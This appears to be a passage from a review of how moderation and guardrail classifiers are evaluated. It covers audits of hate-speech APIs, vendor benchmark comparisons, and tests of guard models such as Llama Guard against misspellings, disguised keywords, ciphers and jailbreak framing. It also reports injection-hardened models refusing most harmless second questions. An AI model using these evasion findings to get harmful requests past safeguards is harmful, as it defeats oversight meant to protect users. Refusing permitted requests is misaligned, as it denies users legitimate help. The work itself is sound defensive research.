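OpenAI has two possible miss rates on ToxiGen because the published figures conflict. Hartmann and colleagues report a miss rate of 33.2%, a false positive rate of 5.6% and an accuracy of 70.3%. Half the texts were hateful, so those two error rates would give an accuracy of about 81%. If the reported accuracy and false positive rate are correct, the miss rate is about 54%, which fits better with the difficulty the other services had.

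Every service missed a larger share of the hate in SBIC and ToxiGen than in the two datasets of explicit hate. Google's miss rates were comparatively low only because it flagged so much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though half of the 400 were harmless.

Some of the misses come from the threshold rather than the classifier. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts but flagged only about 1% of the harmless ones. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.83, meaning a randomly chosen hateful text had an 83% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate.

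### What the services were reacting to

To find out why the services made these errors, the researchers compared hate scores for about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. One sentence named a marginalised group and the other named the corresponding majority group. Scores were higher for most marginalised groups, though often only slightly. Naming gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while naming Latino people tended to lower it.

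The researchers also hid individual words to estimate how much each contributed to a misclassification. Words such as "gay" and "jews" were among the strongest causes of false alarms, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts get through. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the services treated the name of a group as a sign of hate, which can lead them to flag neutral sentences that name a group and miss hateful ones that don't.

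Two of the researchers sorted 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by apparent cause. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false alarms and 27% of Microsoft's. Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, made up 6% to 9% of the false alarms at every service, so a forum that automatically deleted flagged posts would sometimes have silenced people objecting to abuse. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up as much as 10%.

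These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service blocks counter-speech. The same problem affects the audit's most relevant finding on deliberate evasion. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and spelling variations for no more than 3%. Hartmann and colleagues infer that spelling gives the services less trouble than implicit hate does. But if the datasets contain few misspelled texts, misspellings will cause few of the misses however badly the services handle them. To measure how well the services handle misspellings, a tester has to misspell texts on purpose.

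The labels are also imperfect. The two coders thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were actually hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful. The true error rates may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table, but the labeling errors are too few to explain a miss rate above 50%.

The audit also provides a check on Jigsaw's published results for Perspective. Jigsaw reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out test. The auditors got 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had released, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figures were accurate for text like its own but much too high for other kinds of hate speech.

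### What has happened to the audited services

Three of the five services have closed or have a closing date.

- **OpenAI** shut down its text-moderation models, the generation in use during the audit, on 27 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The replacement is omni-moderation. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages, but that doesn't show how much less implicit hate the new model misses.
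- **Microsoft** deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027, according to Microsoft's notice to customers. Azure AI Content Safety replaces it. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the old product had a built-in list of terms and classifiers for English only, while the new one has no such list and works in many languages.
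- **Jigsaw** will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and offers no help with migration, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

AWS has closed Amazon Comprehend's prompt safety classification to new customers and recommends Bedrock Guardrails instead, according to its *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. The closure doesn't cover Comprehend's separate toxicity detection feature, which AWS still documents in *DetectToxicContent*. Google's text moderation is part of version 2 of its Natural Language API, which Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* list as a public preview from August 2023.

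The audit's figures for OpenAI and Microsoft therefore describe products that a new customer wouldn't choose, but its methods can still be used to test the newer ones. Anyone considering Azure AI Content Safety could repeat the experiment with the group names in an afternoon, which is worth doing because the product may still rely on the old shortcut.

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) audited image moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google and found that simple alterations made all three pass some images they had previously flagged. Vulnerability varied by provider and kind of harm. The results do not show how often the same companies miss harmful text.

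### Comparisons by companies that sell guardrails

Guardrail sellers also publish comparisons, usually of named, current products. The seller's own product tends to rank first. The table shows prompt-attack detection results from two of these comparisons, with the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

| | NeuralTrust, July 2026 | Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* |
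|---|---|---|
| Seller's own product | 92.0%, 2.3% | 82.6%, 5.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 74.1%, 0.0% | 46.3%, 9.8% |
| Microsoft's prompt-attack detection | 33.0%, 0.0% | 27.3%, 2.8% |

The two sellers report very different results for Amazon Bedrock. One found that it caught three quarters of attacks with almost no false alarms. The other found that it caught fewer than half and wrongly flagged one in ten harmless prompts. The tests were 11 months apart and used different prompts and languages, so both results could be accurate, but a buyer can't assume that either detection rate holds for Bedrock in general.

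Settings may explain some of the difference. Johnston reports that Bedrock's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.382 in French but 0.011 in Chinese. This gap would be expected if Alice tested Amazon's Classic tier, which handles French but not Chinese. The summary doesn't name the tier. If it was Classic, a customer could have chosen a better filter from Amazon.

NeuralTrust claims an 18-point lead over Bedrock "at matched false-positive rates", but its table shows that the rates don't match. NeuralTrust's detector flagged 2.3% of harmless prompts, and Bedrock flagged 0.0%. In the million-request service above, NeuralTrust's detector would block about 920 attacks and 23,000 harmless requests. Bedrock would block 741 attacks and, allowing for rounding, at most about 500 harmless requests. Many customers would prefer Bedrock on those numbers. A fair comparison would raise NeuralTrust's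 threshold until its false-positive rate matched Bedrock's, and then count the attacks each detector caught.

Sellers can come first in their own tests without falsifying anything, because they choose the prompts, decide what counts as an attack, and may have trained their product on similar material. NeuralTrust acknowledges a "home-field advantage" because it built the test around its own categories of attack. It also altered the prompts in ten ways but reports those results only for its own models, so they don't show whether its rivals perform better or worse. Companies also have little reason to publish comparisons that their products lose, so even a set of honest reports would favour the sellers' products.

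The most believable results in these comparisons are the ones that don't favor the vendor that ran them. NeuralTrust reports that Amazon's filter caught 97% of identity-based hate and Microsoft's caught 98%, compared with 94% for its own. Both vendors that ran comparisons also found that Microsoft's detector missed most of their attacks. Their agreement gives Microsoft customers some reason to run a test, though it is weaker evidence than agreement between two testers with nothing to sell.

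Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest, because doubts about the platforms' built-in filters could help it sell additional protection. But it left its own products out of the comparison and hid the platforms' names, so the comparison couldn't steer customers towards or away from any one platform. Its results therefore deserve more weight than the sellers' rankings.

### What an outside audit can't see

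An audit measures a service on the days of the test, and the provider may change the model afterwards without telling anyone. The best-documented case is Perspective. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts, with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by a net 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a public ranking of toxicity. Someone comparing an old score with a new one could therefore have mistaken an update to the classifier for progress in the models.

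*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Jigsaw had warned that scores might change without notice. The paper recommends recording the date of every score and regularly rescoring a fixed set of control texts. A customer can do the same with a few hundred texts, and a sudden change in the verdicts would suggest that the provider had replaced the model. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, so the five services were probably stable over the spring of 2024, though they may have changed since.

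Sometimes an audited model is no longer available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit of four language models. When the researchers returned, the provider still served only one of them under the same name.

Auditors also rarely know what a classifier's training data contained. JailbreakBench is public, so the companies behind Platforms 2 and 3 could have trained their filters on the same jailbreaks that Unit 42 used. If they did, the detection rates above 90% would partly reflect memorized examples, and new jailbreaks would get through more often. Likewise, any provider could have trained on Civil Comments, the dataset on which Amazon and Perspective did best. An auditor can show that a service treats the word "gay" as a sign of hate, but can't establish which texts caused this without seeing the training data.

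Undocumented limits in a service can mislead auditors. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* notes that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation omitted. An auditor who submitted longer texts might have mistaken the effects of this limit for classifier errors.

Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names to avoid biasing readers, so nobody else can repeat the test on the same products or check whether the researchers configured them properly. Customers also can't tell which results are out of date. The test came before Amazon's Standard tier and the detection model that Google introduced in May 2026, but readers don't know whether either company's platform was among the three tested. A buyer can conclude that large platforms differed greatly in early 2025, but can't tell which of them to avoid now.

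## Controlled experiments with altered text

An audit shows how often a service makes mistakes but rarely why, because its texts differ in many ways at once. In a controlled experiment, the tester takes prompts that a classifier labels correctly, changes one defined thing in each, and runs the classifier again. Each altered prompt is compared with its original, so the change in the error rate measures the effect of the alteration.

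These experiments work only if the altered text keeps its original meaning. If a rewording turns a harmful request into a vague one, a classifier that stops flagging it hasn't made a mistake. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests guard models on paraphrases and uses an LLM judge to discard any that changed the meaning.

The tester also needs to alter harmless prompts in the same way. Otherwise a classifier that flags anything odd-looking will appear robust.

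### Fifteen models and 200 prompts

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) describe a controlled experiment with altered text that they ran at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They tested 13 guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They also tested one general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, with two different safety prompts. The test prompts were 100 unsafe ones from SimpleSafetyTests, a public set of blunt and very harmful requests, and 100 safe ones.

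The alterations fall into five classes: misspelling, disguised keywords, ciphers, veiled wording (euphemism and hints) and adversarial framing, which places the request inside a jailbreak. Most LLMs can still interpret text altered in the first four ways, so a prompt that gets past the guardrail may work on the model behind it. The researchers wrote the veiled versions by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

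They tried five kinds of misspelling and six kinds of disguise. They report a result for each kind and a worst case, which counts a prompt as missed if any of its versions went undetected. The table gives miss rates for six of the models.

| Model | Unaltered | Worst misspelling | Worst disguise | Veiled wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 30% or 32% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% | 50% | 34% |
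| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice, because it accounted for 56% of all guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025. Its false negative rate rose from 0.01 to 0.20 under the worst misspelling and to 0.30 under the worst disguise. (The paper's text says 0.30 and its results table says 0.32.)

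These worst-case figures apply to a user who tries every version of a prompt. When the researchers applied a single kind of misspelling to all the prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6% and 13%. If the misses for each of the five kinds had been independent, the worst case would have been about 39%. It was 20%, so the same prompts must have been missed repeatedly. They may be the ones that the model had barely caught in their original form.

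Ciphers were far more effective. In the worst case, all 100 unsafe prompts got past 12 of the 15 models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 guard models, found that newer models are still vulnerable to encoded prompts.

### What 100 prompts can establish

A miss rate of 20% on 100 prompts is only an estimate of the rate on all prompts of that kind. Its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04.

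The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.13 to 0.29, using the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples. This overlaps with the interval for the worst disguise, so the study is only weak evidence that disguises are harder for this model than misspellings.

It is much stronger evidence that misspelling does some harm. The most damaging single kind of misspelling raised Llama Guard 3 8B's misses from 1 to 13, so at least 12 prompts changed from caught to missed and at most one changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 500 experiments.

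Even a model that misses none of 100 prompts could have a true miss rate of nearly 4%. That interval applies only to prompts as blunt as these, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that their good results may not carry over to subtler requests. The study also used only English, mostly covered models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and left out commercial moderation services.

### What the safe prompts revealed

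Misspelling and disguise rarely got unsafe prompts past Granite Guardian, in large part because it flagged irregular text of any kind, even in safe prompts. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false positive rate.

| Alteration | Granite Guardian 3 2B | Granite Guardian 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1%, 3% | 0%, 1% | 1%, 0% |
| Mixed misspellings | 0%, 50% | 1%, 11% | 8%, 0% |
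| One disguise | 0%, 21% | 0%, 1% | 3%, 0% |
| Another disguise | 0%, 99% | 0%, 92% | 10%, 21% |
| One cipher | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Under the second disguise, Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every harmful prompt but also flagged 99 of the 100 harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy was 50.5%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama Guard 3 8B missed ten harmful prompts but flagged far fewer harmless ones, and its balanced accuracy was 84.5%. Comparing only miss rates would therefore favor Granite Guardian despite its much lower balanced accuracy.

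On enciphered text, one Granite model flagged everything and the other flagged nothing. Their miss rates were therefore 0% and 100%, even though neither could decode the text.

But some of Granite Guardian's robustness is real. Under the first disguise, the 8B version caught all the harmful prompts and flagged only one harmless prompt. With mixed misspellings, its balanced accuracy was 94%, close to Llama Guard's 96%. Granite Guardian also did well on veiled wording, but the study has no veiled versions of the safe prompts, so it is unclear whether the model detected the harmful meaning or would flag any veiled wording.

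These false alarms would affect ordinary users, since many people misspell keywords in innocent questions, especially on a phone or in a second language, even though few disguise them. If 50,000 of a service's harmless requests contained misspellings like those in the experiment, Granite Guardian 3 8B would flag about 5,500 of them, compared with about 500 if everything were spelled correctly.

MD-Judge flagged all of the harmful requests that the researchers placed inside published jailbreak templates, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests in the same templates. Those harmless requests count as errors if the classifier is meant to judge content, but not if it is meant to detect attacks.

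To test whether some models had only learned to recognise a well-known jailbreak, the researchers reworded it but kept its logic. Granite Guardian 3 8B missed none of the harmful requests in the original wording, but in the worst case it missed 29% in the new wording. The 2B version's miss rate rose from 0% to 98%. Both models had flagged nearly all the harmless requests in the original wording, which also suggests that they were responding to the template rather than the request inside it.

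### Alterations that make a classifier stricter

Altering text doesn't always raise the miss rate. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested 15 guard models on Russian requests, with harmful and harmless ones altered in the same eight ways. Twelve models missed more harmful requests after the alterations, but the other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer.

The alterations affected Llama Guard 4 the most, a newer model than any in the Joint Research Centre study. Its miss rate fell from 38% to 16%, while its false positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. Its balanced accuracy rose only from about 78% to 80%, so the alterations acted much like a lower threshold for flagging text.

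The rise in false positives is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because the unaltered set included thousands of harmless requests that the researchers never altered, and many of those were easier to classify. The false positive rate for their own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, rose from 1.6% on the whole unaltered set to 13.9% on the altered requests. On the harmless requests they did alter, the rate was already 5.3% before the changes. The miss rates are easier to compare because the harmful requests were the same before and after alteration.

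Detectors of AI-written text do a different job from guardrails, but testing them by altering only the machine-written text has the same flaw. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on two collections of human and machine writing. When they altered only the machine text, detection appeared to improve in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration. None showed a statistically significant improvement once they altered the human text too. In the worst cases, a detector set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents flagged every altered human document.

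*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports an experiment that left the prompt unchanged but added retrieved documents to the text a guardrail examined. The input guardrails changed their verdicts in about 14% of cases for safe queries, and at a similar rate for unsafe ones. Adding harmless encyclopedia articles made "safe" verdicts more likely, which reduced false alarms but also caused the guardrails to miss more harmful requests. An assistant that searches documents before answering therefore needs its guardrails tested with retrieved documents included.

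### Prompt-attack detectors and Microsoft's response

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six prompt-attack detectors, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. All six performed worse on altered text, and their ranking changed with the kind of alteration.

Microsoft has responded publicly to an earlier report on the same service by Mindgard, an AI security company whose chief executive, Peter Garraghan, is also one of the study's authors. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the company reported weaknesses in Microsoft's text moderation and Prompt Shield between March and June 2024. Microsoft rated the issue as moderate in severity and had deployed stronger mitigations by October. Knowles (2024), in *Mindgard reveals vulnerabilities in Azure AI content safety*, also reports that Microsoft acknowledged the findings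 and improved its detection. Neither account gives error rates after the fix, so customers can't tell how much it helped.

In its severity guide for AI systems, Microsoft rates an altered input as critical if an attacker could use it to steal another user's data without any action by that user. It assesses harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. A filter failure that only lets abusive text through may therefore rank well below one that exposes data, even though the classifier made the same kind of mistake.

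### Why classifiers fail on different alterations

Tokenization may be part of the explanation. Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar ones. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that, across five tokenizers, character edits changed the sequence of tokens six to ten times as much as word edits did. These measurements establish the mechanism for language and embedding models, but its link to missed harmful prompts in guard models is still an inference. Tokenization also can't be the whole explanation, because veiled wording uses ordinary words and still got 32% of prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B.

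The effect of training data has better experimental support. When Oblakov and colleagues removed one kind of alteration from the training data of an earlier version of the model, the miss rate on that alteration rose from 36% to 63%. A model can therefore learn to handle an alteration from examples. But alterations missing from the training data weren't always harder to catch. Of the three that the released model had never seen in training, one produced its highest miss rate, 31%, and the other two produced its lowest.

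Training on altered text can also increase false alarms. Over six rounds of added data, the researchers' model tended either to catch more altered harmful requests and flag more altered harmless ones, or to do less of both. This trade-off remained even though they included altered examples of both kinds. The cause may be their data or the model's small size, since every version had 0.6 billion parameters.

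The evidence on model size is mixed. In the Russian test, the large, medium and small versions of Qwen3Guard missed 15%, 18% and 21% of altered requests, respectively. But the small version also missed more unaltered requests than the large one, and alteration raised both models' miss rates by about seven points. In another family, YuFeng-XGuard, alteration added 11 points for the large model and 19 for the small one. In the Joint Research Centre results, Llama Guard 3 8B handled misspellings much better than the 1B version, but the two sizes of ShieldGemma had identical miss rates under the worst disguise. Neither study trained several sizes of model on the same data, which a proper test of size would require.

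Oblakov and colleagues compared two versions of their model trained on the same data. One generated the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the other had a standard classification output. The generating version had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 0.898, compared with 0.822 for the other. The comparison covers only one model, and the scores pool altered and unaltered requests, so it doesn't show that guard models are generally more robust than encoder classifiers.

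A common explanation for the weakness of small detectors is that they are trained on much narrower data than the models they protect, so a model may correctly interpret text that its detector can't. A researcher discussing the six-detector study makes this argument in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*. The explanation is plausible and fits the Russian experiment on training data, but it remains untested, because the six-detector study did not include training the same detector on broader data to see whether the gap closed.

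Classifiers of the same type can also respond differently to the same alteration. Shill and Nandi ran one detection method with two underlying language models. Replacing letters with look-alikes raised the apparent accuracy of one and lowered the other's. A buyer therefore can't assume that a result for one product holds for another built on the same principle.

### What input clean-up can repair

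A service can reverse some alterations before passing the text to the classifier. This process, called normalisation or sanitisation, usually involves deleting invisible characters, collapsing repeated spaces and converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones. Shill and Nandi measured how much of their detectors' normal performance each step restored.

| Alteration | Detection after clean-up, as a share of the normal rate |
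|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 100% for all nine detectors |
| Extra spaces between words | 90% to 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 86% to 104%, with a conversion table matched to the test |
| Replacing words with synonyms | No repair possible |

Clean-up exactly restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters. It also removed the false alarms. One detector had flagged 98% of the human-written documents with invisible characters, and clean-up brought that rate back down to 1%.

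Clean-up with a longer list of look-alike characters isn't always better. The official list from Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, is far longer than the 47 pairs the researchers chose. It converted more of the substituted letters, but it also rewrote 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short list. The long list raised false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short list raised them for none.

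Character clean-up can't fix an ordinary misspelling, because every letter in it is already valid. A spelling corrector might, but it can also change the meaning of the text. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, found that spell correction could spoil a valid instruction. In a moderation service, a corrector might turn an unusual name or a word from another language into something offensive. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that clean-up might reduce the misspelling problem, but didn't test this.

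Catching harmful text written in cipher requires a decoder, which works only for the codes its developers anticipated. Cleaning the text doesn't help with veiled wording, because every word is spelled correctly and the harm lies in what the sentence implies. To catch it, a classifier must be able to detect that implication.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that it was better to train the detector on raw text and clean only incoming text. Cleaning incoming text was an effective defence, but cleaning the training data removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

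Published miss rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether the tester cleaned the text first. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, has no built-in clean-up, so a service that adds its own might get better results on certain alterations than those in the Russian test. Before using the clean-up, the service should test it on a sample of its own harmless traffic and count the texts it changes and the new false alarms that result.

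## Benchmarks with unfamiliar attacks and harmless look-alikes

The experiments with altered text start from prompts that researchers already have. A real service also receives attacks that nobody has collected yet, and harmless text that resembles an attack. Both are distribution shifts, so a good score on familiar collections does not reliably predict how a detector will handle either.

### Recognising the wording of known attacks

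If most attacks in a training set tell a model to "disregard" its instructions, and few of the harmless texts contain that word, a classifier can separate the two groups by looking for the word alone. This shortcut also works on test texts from the same collection, but it misses attacks that are worded differently and flags a student's question about why the word is dangerous.

Such shortcuts are easy to see in a word-frequency classifier, which gives each word a weight. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one to detect prompt injection. Apart from very common words like "and", the words that raised its scores most included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

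In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) deliberately introduced the shortcut by adding indicators for typical attack phrases to a word-frequency classifier. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on texts from the same collections as the training data. But on a test whose harmless texts contained attack-like words, the share of attacks it caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 54% to 5%.

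Testing a classifier on a dataset kept entirely out of training can expose shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with each of 17 datasets in turn. Eleven of them contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier could score well on a random split just by recognising which dataset a text came from.

Researchers can also test detectors on harmless text that contains words common in attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 113 such prompts, then tested them again on the same prompts with those words removed.

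| Detector | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54% | 24% |
| Lakera Guard | 58% | 48% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 12% | 2% |
| FMOPS | 87% | 79% |
| Deepset | 88% | 87% |

The words caused more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and nearly all of Prompt Guard 2's. They explain little about the other three, which flagged about half or more of the prompts even when the words were absent.

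### Models trained to resist injection

Li and colleagues also studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train the language model itself to resist injection. Neither method uses a separate classifier, so the errors are refusals by the model.

The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original Llama 3 refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1% and 90%. Attacks often come late in the training examples, so the models had probably learned to treat whatever came second as an attack. StruQ trains a model to obey one field of the prompt and ignore instructions in another, so treating a second request as a possible attack is close to what its designers wanted. Refusing 90% of harmless second questions is still a serious drawback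 for an assistant whose users ask two things at once.

The evidence that suspicious words cause false refusals is much weaker for these models. Llama 3 with StruQ refused 14 of the 113 prompts, compared with 8 for the original model, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none. The paper's headline figure, a rise in false refusals of up to 50%, comes from Lakera Guard, a separate classifier. That figure also compares two different sets of prompts, so the table above is a better guide to the effect of suspicious words.

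### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure missed attacks and false alarms together. They fixed the training, validation and test sets and published checksums so anyone can verify that the files haven't changed. They kept all rephrasings of a text in the same set, so a detector couldn't train on one version and be tested on another. They also set every threshold before running the harder tests.

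The ordinary test has 3,918 texts. A further 1,472 harmless texts discuss security, system prompts or similar topics without attacking anything. The researchers selected 872 of these by topic from three public collections of prompts, and the other 600 were written for the benchmark. Two annotators checked 200 of these texts and agreed on whether the text was harmless in 199 cases.

The researchers trained the first three detectors in the table themselves and used the other four as released. All results use the default threshold. The miss rates for the first three are calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

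| Detector | Attacks missed, ordinary test | Public look-alikes flagged | Written look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 2% | 46% | 33% |
| DistilBERT | 1% | 46% | 48% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1% | 31% | 48% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 6% | 83% | 77% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63% | 10% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 58% | 24% | 10% |

DeBERTa-v3 performed excellently on the ordinary test, where it also flagged only about 1% of harmless texts. But a security help desk that chose it on that basis might end up blocking a third of its customers' questions. ProtectAI v2 flagged far fewer of the public look-alikes but missed 14% of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms than most but missed more than half of the attacks. Shire and Kim classify both as general safety models, so they may have missed some attacks because they are meant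 for a different task.

A simple list of suspicious phrases did worst of all. It caught 3.5% of the attacks and flagged 23% of the look-alikes.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem for the three detectors the researchers trained. The targets were an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public look-alikes. No threshold met both targets in any of the five training runs per detector. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false positive rates were between 23% and 28%. In one run, DeBERTa-v3 wrongly classified 32% of all the look-alikes as attacks with high confidence, giving them scores of 0.9 or more.

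Results varied widely across the other tests, so a single average can mislead. DistilBERT missed 56% of attacks that used programming vocabulary but flagged only 3% of harmless code. On legal texts, it missed almost no attacks but flagged about 25% of harmless passages. The three trained detectors missed only 1% to 3% of attacks with disguised characters, but the training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so this doesn't show that they could handle a new one.

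These false positive rates don't predict how often a detector would block ordinary users, because the researchers selected texts likely to be flagged by mistake. The rate also depends heavily on the source. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 37% of the look-alikes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but only 5% of those from Dolly, a set of instructions written for training models. LMSYS supplied three quarters of the public look-alikes, so a different mixture would have given a very different overall rate.

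### What training on look-alikes fixed

One possible remedy for over-defence is to add harmless look-alikes to the training data. Shire and Kim retrained two detectors after adding 419 specially written examples, none of which appeared in the test.

| False positive rate | DeBERTa-v3 before | DeBERTa-v3 after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written look-alikes | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
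| Public look-alikes | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The training nearly eliminated false alarms on look-alikes written in the same way, but DeBERTa-v3 improved by less than half a point on public look-alikes. DistilBERT improved by seven points, though its results varied so much between training runs that the gain could be due to chance. Performance barely changed on the ordinary test and fell slightly on specialist subjects such as law and code.

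The detectors most likely learned what the written look-alikes had in common, which is another shortcut. Training on 100, 200, 300 or 419 of these examples made no consistent difference to results on the public look-alikes. Shire and Kim didn't try training on harmless prompts from the public collections, so the remedy might still work with better examples. But their experiment does show that a developer who writes the look-alikes for both training and testing can report almost no over-defence while users see little improvement.

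Harmless prompts are hard to classify partly because real users give a lot of instructions. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the public look-alikes that told the model to play a role, imagine a situation or carry out a command, compared with 25% of the rest. A benchmark whose look-alikes only mention security terms would miss much of this problem.

### Rankings when false positives must stay low

Akinrele and Gowda asked whether the best detector stays the best when the test data change. They trained on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a prompt-injection dataset from the company Deepset. They then used three tests, which they call regimes, from sources they had kept out of training:

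- harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca (768 prompts)
- injections from a public dataset with harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection built around words common in attacks (678 prompts)
- the Qualifire benchmark of injections and harmless prompts (3,986 prompts)

Each cell gives the shares of attacks caught at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, averaged over three training runs. RoBERTa is another encoder classifier.

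| Detector | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 11%, 28%, 40% | 23%, 54%, 75% | 4%, 15%, 28% |
| DeBERTa | 34%, 52%, 59% | 35%, 60%, 64% | 10%, 29%, 45% |
| RoBERTa | 44%, 58%, 63% | 11%, 35%, 57% | 10%, 31%, 47% |

RoBERTa did best on HarmBench and Alpaca but worst on the NotInject test at every false positive rate. On that test, DeBERTa led at 1% and 5%, while the word-frequency classifier led at 10% and had the best macro-F1, 0.81. A buyer who went by macro-F1 would choose the word-frequency classifier, but one who could tolerate only 1% false positives might prefer DeBERTa. That would be risky, because DeBERTa's results on this test varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points in its detection rate at 5%.

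The ranking of ProtectAI v2, an existing detector that the open-source toolkit LLM Guard uses to detect injections, also changed between benchmarks. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught one of the 339 attacks in the NotInject test. On Qualifire it caught 33%, slightly more than any detector the researchers had trained. A vendor could therefore make the detector look strong, or a competitor could make it look weak, by accurately reporting only one of these results.

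The low detection rates on Qualifire don't show that encoders are useless, because the training set was tiny and only the Deepset part was specifically about injection. The HarmBench test contains plainly harmful requests rather than injections, so the regimes differ in the task as well as in the source of the attacks. The study is better evidence that rankings are unstable than that any of these detectors is good or bad.

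The researchers' test on familiar data also had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.5%. "Detection at 1%" on that test therefore means detection with no false alarms, and DeBERTa's 74% depends on the score of one harmless prompt, the highest-scoring one.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

Providers may have trained on the public jailbreaks in Unit 42's audit, but no developer can have trained on newly written prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

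Comparing accuracies overstates the problem for some models. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a model that let almost everything through would score higher on the public set. The published totals allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each model caught. The estimates include ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each model got right.

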